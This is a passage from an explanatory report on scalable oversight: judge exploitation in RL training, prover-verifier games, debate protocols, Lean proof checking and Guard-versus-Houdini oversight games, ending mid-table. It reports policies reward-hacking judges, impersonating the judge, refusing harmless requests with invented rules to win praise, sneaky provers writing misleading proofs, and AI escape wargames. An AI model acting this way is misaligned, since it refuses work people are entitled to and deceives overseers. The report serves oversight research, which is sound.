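Raychev and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment with newer models and a wider range of policy sizes. Their policies wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge picked one, and training made the chosen story more likely relative to the other. The gold judge, with 32 billion parameters, had learned from votes on Reddit and agreed with those votes on 79% of new pairs. It then labelled the stories from which the smaller judges learned. These are the highest gold ratings for judges that answer without reasoning, averaged over each run's five best moments:

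| Policy | Judge | Capacity ratio | Gold rating (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 1.0 | 1467 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 2.0 | 1513 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 3.5 | 1630 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 0.5 | 1645 |

The best policy was trained against a judge half its size. Enlarging the judge from 4 to 14 billion parameters helped the smaller policy almost as much as doubling the policy's own size. On the usual Elo scale, the 163-point improvement means the gold judge would prefer the new policy's story about 72% of the time. Across all runs with judges of this kind, a fitted trend gave 136 points for each doubling of the judge's size and 176 for each doubling of the policy's.

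Policy size did seem to affect the timing of exploitation when the judges reasoned before answering. Against a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked after about 130 steps, the 4-billion-parameter policy after about 320, and the two smaller policies after about 460, near the end of the run. This appears to conflict with Gao and colleagues' result, but they measured distance from the starting policy, and a larger policy might cover that distance in fewer steps.

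A high gold rating did not guarantee good stories. In the non-reasoning run where the policy and judge each had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the run's best point opened with the same line. The gold judge was given only two stories at a time, so it could not detect this repetition across the full set.

### Known answers instead of a gold judge

Mathematics problems avoid the need to trust another model, because the correct answers are known. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school problems. Each judge was an ordinary chat model that read a solution and answered yes or no to whether its final answer was correct. It had no answer key and no special training. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct solutions before training, then tracked how many wrong ones it accepted.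 For the smaller policy:

| Judge | Capacity ratio | Wrong solutions accepted before training | After 100 to 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 3.0 | 43% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 3.1 | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6.3 | 27% | 86% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 6.6 | 45% | 91% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 14.9 | 27% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.5 | 16% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 16.4 | 28% | 76% |

This strongly supports prediction 4, that a larger evaluator without adversarial training can still be exploited. Even a judge 16 times larger than the policy came to accept most of its wrong answers. These were fluent solutions containing a mistake, not strange strings of symbols. In one, the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The Qwen judge with 7 billion parameters accepted it.

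Accuracy on new problems did not rise by more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12 combinations of policy and judge. The smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 9% or less with either of the two smallest judges in the table. When Wang trained both policies with the answer key instead of a judge, the larger policy gained 5.4 points, so its judges were responsible for its lack of progress. The smaller policy had no clear gain even with the answer key, so its lack of progress may have had another cause.

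Within each family, the larger judge accepted fewer wrong answers by the end of training, as prediction 1 suggests. Judges from different families also differed widely, even at similar sizes. Three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended up accepting 47%, 76% and 89% of the same policy's wrong solutions, so parameter count alone is a poor guide to how reliable a judge will remain during training.

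To separate the effect of the ratio from that of the judge's quality, Wang compared the smaller policy under a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the larger policy under a 7-billion-parameter one. The judge-to-policy capacity ratios were 6.3 and 4.9, respectively. The smaller policy reached the same level of exploitation after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the larger one. If the ratio determined the speed of exploitation, the smaller policy should have taken at least as long. A second comparison showed the same pattern. However, 12 combinations were too few to show statistically that the judge's quality mattered more than the gap between judge and policy.

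Only one judge in this experiment was smaller than its policy, at 0.39 times the size. It was exploited about as quickly as a judge equal in size to the policy. But the smaller judge was nearly as capable as the policy, since it could solve 58.5% of the problems itself, compared with the policy's 61%.

Wang's results do not support Prediction 3, that training first degrades the qualities the evaluator cannot represent. If a weak judge misses arithmetic mistakes, a policy trained against it should make more of them. Wang found arithmetic mistakes in 10 of 40 accepted wrong answers under the smallest Qwen judge, 12 of 40 under the middle one and 9 of 40 under the largest. These samples are small, and nobody had measured in advance which kinds of mistake each judge could spot.

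### A judge that the policy overtakes

The most worrying case for oversight is a policy that becomes more capable than its judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) created this situation in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* by training a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash against a smaller judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge solved about 67% of the validation set of competition-style mathematics problems. The policy started slightly below that level but quickly overtook it.

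Trained only on this judge's verdicts, the policy reached an accuracy of 72.6%, about 6 points above the judge's own. A policy trained with the answer key reached 77.3%. A judge can therefore improve a policy beyond the judge's own level, at least for a while. After the peak, the policy's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, to use authoritative language and to declare problems flawed. The impersonation appeared in about 90% of cases by 30% of the way through training. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

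Developers could avoid the decline by stopping at the peak, but they would need the correct answers to know where it was.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The policy exploited this version faster. The judge's parameter count and the capacity ratio were unchanged, so the difference came from the judge using less computation for each judgement.

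### Does reasoning make a judge harder to exploit?

Accuracy on a fixed set of examples is an unreliable way to choose a judge for training. In the story-writing experiments, judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge on existing stories more often than judges that answered immediately. Yet the judges that answered immediately produced better policies in seven of eight comparisons, according to the same gold judge. Raychev and colleagues also compared copies of one reasoning judge saved at different points in its training. The copy with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later copy with 82.3%.

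Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found the reverse. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open model with about 120 billion parameters, which scored answers to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict these scores, then used those models as judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

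All the policies trained against non-reasoning judges ended up exploiting them. With larger judges, the gold score peaked higher and declined later, but it still declined even when the judge was 3.5 times larger than the policy. Adding a drift penalty did not prevent the decline either. Against reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score rose throughout training.

When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the policy had also learned to fool the gold judge, although it had never trained against that judge. The policy would refuse a harmless request, invent a rule that prohibited it, and add a note praising the refusal. The gold judge was about 15 times larger than the 8-billion-parameter policy, but it failed to detect the trick even after its instructions were rewritten several times. In creative writing, another judge, GPT-4.1, preferred the policy's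 answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

The same trick was fooling both judges, but if nobody had read the answers, the rising gold scores would have looked like evidence against predictions 1 and 4.

Differences in how the judges were trained help explain why the two studies disagree. Liu and colleagues first taught their reasoning judges to imitate the gold judge's reasoning. When they skipped this stage and used only reinforcement learning, as Raychev and colleagues did, the policies exploited the judges in the usual way. Skipping imitation lowered the 8-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the gold judge only from 89 to 86, where 100 is perfect agreement.

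In both studies, the judges that seemed best for training were also the most similar to the gold judge. The gold judge for the stories answered without reasoning, while gpt-oss-120b reasoned first. Raychev and colleagues acknowledge that shared preferences could explain part of their result. When they asked a different model with 235 billion parameters to compare stories from the two kinds of training, it chose those from the non-reasoning judges in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split.

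Liu and colleagues trained judges that reasoned for an average of 43, 200 or 982 tokens. Gold scores declined most severely for policies trained against the judge with the shortest reasoning. But policies trained against the best-performing judge fooled the gold judge, so this comparison can't show that longer reasoning by the judge led to better answers.

### What retraining the judge should achieve

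Prediction 5 is that an evaluator that stops learning eventually fails, whatever the capacity ratio. The formulas from Gao and colleagues imply the same, because the gold score in them eventually falls below its starting value whenever $\beta$ is above zero, however large the reward model is. But they fitted the formulas over a limited range, and the formulas may not hold for much longer training or much larger reward models.

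Developers can collect new labels and retrain the reward model as the policy changes. Suppose they do this so that the total distance $d$ is split into $k$ equal stages. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and distances add up, the gold score at the end is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, a single run over a distance of 12.2 brings the gold score back to zero, while splitting it into two stages gives a gain of about 1.7. Gao and colleagues did not test this calculation, and they point out that it must fail at some point, since it implies unlimited gains as stages are added. It also assumes that the new labels are correct, and retraining cannot fix a mistake that the people or models providing the labels keep making.

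### Prover-verifier games

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, retrained a small evaluator repeatedly against a much larger model. The large model, called the prover, solves grade-school mathematics problems in one of two roles. As the helpful prover, it tries to write correct solutions that convince a verifier. As the sneaky prover, it tries to write convincing solutions with wrong answers. Each round works as follows:

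1. A fresh copy of the verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The solutions come from the original prover and the provers of all previous rounds.
2. The verifier is then fixed, and a fresh copy of the prover trains against it. A prompt assigns it one of the two roles at random.
3. The new prover's solutions join the verifier's training data for the next round.

The prover's reward depends on whether the verifier scores its solution above the average for that problem. A solution that scores below average earns −1. If a solution scores 1.5 above average, the sneaky prover earns 1.5 if it is wrong and −1.5 if it is correct, and the helpful prover's rewards are reversed. An answer key determines which solutions are correct, so the verifier can learn from its own mistakes without being more capable than the prover.

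In the main experiment, the verifier's initial training used a thousandth as much computation as the prover's. If the amount of training data grew in proportion to the number of parameters, the verifier had roughly a thirtieth as many parameters. As the rounds went on, the sneaky prover needed more and more steps to find convincing wrong solutions, and its mistakes became subtler, with one small flaw in place of several obvious ones.

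Kirchner and colleagues then trained separate attackers against the verifiers. After the first round, no attacker managed within 8,000 steps to exploit a verifier that had a hundredth of the prover's training compute. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained exploitable until the fifth round. This fits prediction 2, that a larger evaluator that keeps learning helps even when it is smaller than the policy.

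Larger verifiers helped only up to a point. A verifier the same size as the prover did not become more robust from round to round, and its provers wrote accurate but hard-to-follow solutions. Training was unstable with a verifier that had used a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, and that a very small verifier can be too weak to check the work at all. They could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause in either case.

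These results also limit prediction 5. The verifier was frozen during each round, yet some small verifiers survived 8,000 steps of attack after earlier rounds had exposed them to sneaky solutions. They might still have failed under longer or different attacks. In a variant where the prover was rewarded only for a high verifier score, each round continued until the prover's accuracy dropped below 20%. Retraining generally delayed this collapse, and with medium-sized verifiers it eventually no longer occurred within the 8,000 steps.

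Training a judge on attacks has also helped outside these games. Wang cites *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025), which found short sequences of tokens that make judges accept wrong answers. When a judge trained on these sequences was used to train a policy, the number of wrongly accepted answers no longer rose suddenly.

### Solutions that people can check

Kirchner and colleagues cared about the verifier mainly as a stand-in for people. They asked 75 labellers to decide within 45 seconds whether each solution was correct, and analysed nearly 16,000 judgements after excluding four labellers who did no better than chance.

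A prover trained only to get the right answer became the most accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. Labellers took longer to judge them and made more mistakes. The helpful prover's solutions became more accurate and easier to judge over successive rounds. By the end, they were as easy to check as the original model's and were correct much more often.

This training gave lower accuracy than training for correctness alone would have, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. They suggest that developers might avoid it by letting one model solve the problem without requiring clarity and training another to rewrite the solution clearly.

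Labellers also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes in later rounds, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. So the training that makes honest solutions easier to check also produces a model better at misleading people.

### Discriminators for language models

A judge can also learn continuously alongside the policy, as in a GAN. Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, used this arrangement to make a student model imitate a stronger teacher whose text they could see but whose internal probabilities they could not. The student writes answers, and a discriminator learns to tell them from the teacher's. *SODA* (2026) describes the procedure:

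1. The student first learns to copy the teacher's answers, while the discriminator learns to give the teacher's answers higher scores than the student's.
2. The student then writes new answers, and reinforcement learning makes the ones with high discriminator scores more likely.
3. The discriminator trains on the student's new answers, and the last two steps repeat.

With this method, a 14-billion-parameter student was rated about as highly as its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, on a general conversation test scored by GPT-4o. It consistently did better than a student that only copied the teacher's answers. The discriminator always had a stronger model's answers for comparison, which an overseer of superhuman work would not have.

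Continuous learning brings its own difficulty, since the discriminator's scores depend on the student answers it has seen. An ideal discriminator would score an answer by how much more often the teacher gives it than the student does:

$$\log \frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{student}}(y \mid x)}$$

If the student gives a particular bad answer 20% of the time and the teacher 1% of the time, the score is about −3. Once the student's rate also falls to 1%, the score is zero and nothing discourages the student from returning to that answer. A GAN generator exploits the same kind of forgetting when it moves from one cluster of the data to another. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) makes the scores more stable by keeping some comparisons in the discriminator's training data, while the student still learns from its new answers. The prover-verifier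 games similarly kept solutions from earlier rounds.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Synthetic Data Generation for Argument Mining via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, used a generator and a discriminator with 8 billion parameters each. The generator writes short argumentative texts and labels their claims and supporting reasons. The discriminator is given one real example and three generated ones and must pick out the real one. If it assigns the real example probability $p$, the generator's basic reward is about $-\log p$. This reward is 0.03 when $p$ is 0.97 and 1.39 when the discriminator can only guess, so that $p$ is 0.25.

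The two networks took turns learning for three rounds. In early tests, the generator sometimes earned its reward by copying parts of the real example, which a discriminator is not trained to reject. Zhang and colleagues had to add a separate penalty for similarity, which does not depend on the discriminator's size.

They tested the generated data by training another model on it, whose performance the discriminator could not influence. On a collection of student essays, adding the generated texts raised that model's average score from 71.6 to 75.9. Texts from a generator that had learned only by imitation lowered it to 70.5. An evaluator no larger than the system it judged therefore gave useful feedback, though it had human-labelled examples for comparison and needed help to prevent copying.

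## When can a much weaker checker be enough?

A learned judge has to work out for itself whether an answer is right. Developers can make this easier by requiring the system to supply a certificate, which is extra material that lets a weaker checker confirm the answer.

Finding a factor of 8051 by trial division means testing 2, 3, 5 and the other primes in order until 83, the 23rd prime, divides it exactly. Someone given 83 and 97 needs only one multiplication to confirm that their product is 8051. That multiplication is the same whether a child or a supercomputer found the factors, so it doesn't matter how much more capacity the finder has than the checker.

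NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a checker can confirm in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. One example is "Does 8051 have a factor between 2 and 89?" The definition doesn't limit how much work it takes to find the certificate.

### Questioning an all-powerful prover

Some answers have no known short certificate, but a checker may still be able to confirm them by asking questions. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes an interactive proof, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a statement is true. The verifier should accept true statements and reject false ones with high probability.

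Suppose a colour-blind verifier has two balls that look identical to it, and a prover says that one is red and the other green. The verifier hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether it swapped them. A prover who can see the colours always answers correctly. If the balls are the same colour, the prover can only guess, and the chance of 20 correct guesses in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the verifier can therefore be confident that the colours differ, even though it can't see the difference.

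IP is the class of questions that a polynomial-time verifier can settle by questioning a prover with unlimited computing power. PSPACE is the class that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that the two classes are the same (IP = PSPACE). PSPACE includes all of NP and questions such as who wins a turn-limited game of Go if both sides play perfectly.

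The proof builds on a method for checking enormous sums. Suppose the prover claims that a polynomial $f$ with $n$ variables sums to $T$ over all $2^n$ ways of setting the variables to 0 or 1, with all arithmetic modulo a large prime $p$.

1. The prover sends a polynomial $g(x_1)$, which should be the sum of $f$ over every variable except $x_1$.
2. The verifier checks that $g(0) + g(1) = T$, picks a random number $r$, and asks the prover to justify the value $g(r)$ in the same way, with $x_1$ fixed at $r$.
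3. They repeat this for each remaining variable. The verifier then computes $f$ once, at the random point they have reached.

If $T$ is wrong, the prover has to send a wrong $g$ to pass the check in step 2. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points, so the wrong $g$ has the right value at $r$ with probability at most $d/p$. With 100 variables, the sum has about $10^{30}$ terms. If the degree is 3 and the prime is near a billion, a false total passes all the rounds with probability at most about 300 in a billion.

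In step 3 the verifier needs a formula for $f$ that also works when a variable equals a number such as 417. A person's opinion about whether a contract is fair has no such formula. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that IP = PSPACE is false for computations that consult a black box, and human judgement is a black box for this purpose.

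### Debate before a weak judge

A second prover can get around this obstacle. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems each state an answer to a question and then take turns making short statements. A person reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The systems train by playing this zero-sum game against each other.

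Irving and colleagues proved that for any question in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. The proof uses the fact that one can write every question $q$ in PSPACE as a formula of the form

$$\exists x_0 \, \forall x_1 \, \exists x_2 \cdots \; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots)$$

where $H$ is a quick final check. In words, Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, Alice has a further statement, and so on until the judge agrees with Alice. This is also what it means to have a winning position in a game.

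One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. In each round Alice has to give a count for each half of the disputed range, and Bob picks the half that is wrong:

| Disputed range | Alice's count | Counts for the two halves | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 9 to 16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 13 to 16 |
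| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 15 to 16 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 15 |

Alice now has to claim that 15 is prime, but the judge can see that it is 3 × 5. The judge has only had to do four additions and test one number. If Alice had started with the correct count, Bob would have had no false half to pick. A debate about all the numbers up to $2^{100}$ would take 100 rounds.

Irving and colleagues also imagine a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge has to assess the last statement correctly, but doesn't have to compare every destination.

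A judge may not need to read the whole exchange. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that for any question debate can decide, the judge needs to look at only about $\log n$ places in the transcript, where $n$ is the length of the question.

Debate therefore removes the need for a judge as capable as the systems it judges, at least in theory. But Chen, Kalai and Xi note that it requires the two debaters to be equally able and one of them to be truthful. Irving and colleagues base their hopes for debate on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting.

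### Flaws that neither debater can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano identified a way for a dishonest debater to win against an honest one. They illustrated it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number chosen to be extremely hard to factor. A quick test proves that it is not prime, without revealing any factors. Suppose Alice argues that it is prime because it has no factor below some number $X$ and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which. If he could always pick the false one, repeatedly halving the search range would find a factor in about a thousand rounds.

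This is an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know it contains a flaw, but neither can find it. The PSPACE theorem avoids the problem by giving the debaters unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half is wrong.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, because Bob could explain why a factor is so much harder to find than a mistake in the primality test. But they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying with human debaters. To do this, they choose a plausible supporting claim that has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argue from it, and repeat. The chance that ten independent claims like this are all true is about one in a thousand, but the debater who made them doesn't know which are false.

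An honest argument can look much the same to the judge, since it may also be long and depend on every step. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for the debaters to find a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws could overturn it. Checking 50 random steps of a 1,000-step argument finds a single wrong step 5% of the time, but if 100 steps are wrong, it finds at least one of them more than 99% of the time.

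### Writing the whole argument out

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoid obfuscation by making Alice write out every step of the argument. Bob then points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. Even if Alice has unlimited computing power, Bob needs only slightly more computation than carrying out the whole procedure honestly would take. Alice cannot use the trick with RSA-2048, because ruling out every possible factor one by one would take more than $10^{300}$ lines.

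In the simplest version, the number of human judgements stays the same no matter how long the argument is. But people don't always agree, so in a second version Alice predicts what share of them would accept a step. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on caffeine and learning, and leaves out one study because she predicts that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if close to three-quarters of them find the flaw.

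Small errors in these predictions could add up over a long argument. The theorem therefore assumes that if the share of people who accept each step changes by at most $\delta$, the probability of the final answer changes by at most $K\delta$. The number of human judgements then grows in proportion to $K^2$. This number is fixed but can be large. With the constants in the published protocol, it is about 20 million for $K = 1$.

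The debaters must also predict human judgements accurately, and each must be able to question a separate copy of the other that hasn't seen the debate. The most restrictive assumption is that a person with enough time could check the whole written argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version of an argument people can judge may be far too long for an AI system to write, even when a version another AI system could judge is short.

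### Putting probabilities on the pieces

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let Alice break the argument into parts again, but no longer ask Bob to find the flaw. Each round works as follows:

1. Alice divides the current claim into a few smaller ones.
2. Bob gives a probability that each of these is true.
3. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
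4. They repeat this with the chosen claim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

Alice earns points for correctly identifying errors in Bob's probabilities. If Alice splits the possible factors of RSA-2048 into ten ranges and claims of each range that it doesn't contain the smaller factor, Bob can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know which claim is false either, so she earns nothing on average, whatever she chooses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that leave Alice almost nothing to gain, using not much more computation than Alice does.

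The same tactic can defeat a correct argument if it depends on many uncertain steps. For an honest Alice to win, the argument has to be *stable*. If each smaller claim has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, then

$$P(\text{conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

for some modest number $\rho$. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. The majority survives unless at least a quarter of those favourable studies are wrong, which makes $\rho = 4$. In a chain of 100 steps that all have to hold, a 1% chance of error in each could be enough to overturn the conclusion, so $\rho = 100$.

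An honest Alice must also be able to answer every smaller claim correctly. Neither condition is needed to stop a dishonest Alice, so if they fail, the protocol rejects some correct arguments but still doesn't reward false ones. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in the main theorem. Three of the six researchers found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version includes the new definition.

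Two practical difficulties remain. The bound on Bob's computation grows very quickly with the number of smaller claims per round. Going from four claims to ten multiplies it by about 650,000. The guaranteed reward for honesty is also small. With $\rho = 4$ and a depth of three, it is $1/4^4$, or about 0.004, compared with a maximum final payoff of 1.

Chen, Kalai and Xi remove the second debater when a small share of wrong human answers would not change the conclusion. If the conclusion would stay the same with errors in 5% of the answers, a single prover has to falsify more than 5% to change it, and 100 random checks would miss every false answer less than 1% of the time. Their protocols also have to check that the prover asked the right questions and combined the answers correctly. No interactive proof of this kind works for every computation that relies on human judgement, because some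 conclusions depend on every answer being right.

### Proof checking in the AI mathematics of 2026

Lean, a proof assistant introduced in 2013, is the clearest practical case of a weak checker and a strong prover. A person or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), this automated checking relieves a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally verify every result.

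In 2026, AI systems used Lean for proofs of major open problems:

- In May, Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaProof Nexus had proved nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, as Lean's own website records.
- On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of results from an internal model, with Lean versions of many of the proofs. One result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. It proves that no zero has a real part above 7/8.
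- In November, Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. Mathematicians checked it with con-leche, a new checker whose creator tells the story in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026).

Producing a mathematical result can take far more computation than checking its proof. OpenAI estimates in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Con-leche can check all of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean, in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads.

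A kernel applies fixed rules, but it can still contain bugs. As AI models became good at finding software flaws in 2026, people used them to find several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some mathematicians worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen any agent try this unless someone asked it to.

Lean's developers responded by adding independent kernels, since a false proof would then have to exploit a flaw in each one. Con-leche also comes with a proof that its checking method is consistent, assuming a standard form of set theory is consistent. Anthropic's Claude models wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. A much more capable system can therefore help build its own checker, provided people already have something they trust to check the work.

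### What a proof checker leaves unchecked

Most of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October came without this protection. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that only about 45% had any Lean code. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share of results with a complete formal proof at 42%. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error broke the argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. Leech and colleagues count 14 more manuscripts that needed repairs, and they say such repairs are normal in advanced mathematics.

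A kernel also can't check whether the formal statement matches the question people meant to ask. For whole numbers from zero upwards, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, so 3 − 5 + 5 is 5. Someone who wrote $n - 5 + 5 = n$ with ordinary subtraction in mind could receive a correct proof that the formula is false. An AI system often writes the formal statement as well as the proof. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes AxiomProver, which translates a problem into Lean and then proves it, while a separate checker verifies the proof's steps.

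Leech and colleagues report that four days after OpenAI's release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Xena recommends several tests for AI-written Lean code, and noted in November that nobody had yet applied them systematically to this release.

Checking a statement can still be far easier than checking a proof. OpenAI's paper on the zeta function is 199 pages long, but the formal statement is nine lines and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the function. A mathematician who trusts the kernel needs to read only those nine lines and the definitions behind them. A problem in a field that Mathlib doesn't cover needs new definitions, and a mistake in any of them could change the meaning of the theorem.

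### Telling two distributions apart

A discriminator has to decide whether a picture is real without a certificate. The generator could not easily supply one, because a certificate that its pictures have the same distribution as real ones would have to cover every picture it might produce. If the distributions differ, a certificate of the difference would only lower the generator's score, so training does not reward the generator for providing one. The input bits of a pseudorandom generator would be a certificate of this kind.

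A third system that can tell real pictures from generated ones could prove to a weak checker that they differ, using the same method as with the coloured balls. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose a real or a generated picture, then asks the third system which it is. After 20 correct answers in a row, the checker can be confident that the two distributions differ, even if all the pictures look equally real to it. If the third system fails, the distributions may be identical, or the system may not be good enough to tell them apart.

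### Oversight tasks with and without certificates

A certificate is easiest to obtain when an overseer needs to confirm that something exists:

| Task | What an AI system can supply | What the overseer still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem | A formal proof | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| Show that a program has a bug | An input that triggers the bug | Whether the program's response is wrong |
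| Justify a long contract or a change to software | An argument that a second system can challenge | The disputed step |
| Show that a model has no hidden fault | Usually nothing short | Almost everything |

Debate is most useful for the third kind of task. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine one system writing a large change to a program and another reviewing it. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value, the first system traces the calculation, and the dispute narrows to a single library. The judge then only has to look up which version of the library is in use.

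Ruling out hidden faults is closer to the discriminator's task. Even a thousand records of honest work would not prove that a model never sabotages its work, though one record of sabotage would prove that it sometimes does. Developers can sometimes make a certificate possible by specifying exactly what a program must do and requiring a formal proof that it does so for every input. But nobody has a formal definition of a helpful answer or a safe research plan, so a proof checker cannot verify either.

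## How well do weaker AI overseers judge stronger systems?

When an answer comes without a certificate, an overseer has to rely on its own judgement. Researchers have measured how good that judgement is by having weaker language models oversee stronger ones. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, which covers the widest range of tasks of these studies, Engels and colleagues tried to calculate the chance of successful oversight from the general abilities of the overseer and the system it oversees.

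### Oversight as a game between unequal players

They call the overseer the Guard and the system it oversees the Houdini. Every game ends in a win for one of them. For each kind of game, they played every Guard against every Houdini and recorded how often the Guard won. They then gave each model one rating as a Guard, $E_G$, and another as a Houdini, $E_H$, choosing the ratings that best matched the results under the usual Elo formula:

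$$P(\text{Guard wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

Two sides with equal ratings each win half the time. If the Houdini is rated 400 points higher, the formula gives the Guard a 1/(1 + 10) chance of winning, or about 9%.

These ratings measure skill at one game only. For general ability, $g$, they used scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected a model's rating at a game to follow a sloping line with a flat stretch at each end:

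$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_{\text{low}} & \text{if } g \le g_1 \\ E_{\text{low}} + \alpha\,(g - g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_{\text{high}} & \text{if } g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

A model with general ability below $g_1$ cannot play the game at all, and above $g_2$ further gains in general ability do not improve its play. Between these two points, the slope $\alpha$ measures how much general ability helps. With a slope of 0.5, a model that gains 100 points of general ability gains 50 points at the game.

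The first test used a simple counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 can always win, because the opponent must then leave a total between 17 and 20. The same reasoning makes 11, 6 and 1 winning totals. The models wrote programs to play the game, and the programs' ratings followed the expected shape, levelling off once the models found the winning strategy. Some of the weaker models did not fit the line well.

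### Four oversight games

The main experiments used 14 models, the strongest of which was a version of GPT-4o, in four games:

- **Mafia.** Five villagers, all Guards, try to work out through discussion which other player is secretly eliminating them.
- **Debate.** Two Houdinis defend opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and the Guard picks a winner. When the answer depends on a text, the Guard does not get to read it.
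- **Backdoor Code.** The Houdini adds a hidden fault to a working program. The Guard inspects the program five times, and the majority verdict counts.
- **Wargames.** In a role-play set at a fictional AI company, the Houdini tries to escape and the Guard tries to stop it. Another model narrates five simulated months and decides who won.

General ability helped the two sides to different degrees:

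| Game | Guard's rating as general ability rises | Houdini's rating as general ability rises |
|---|---|---|
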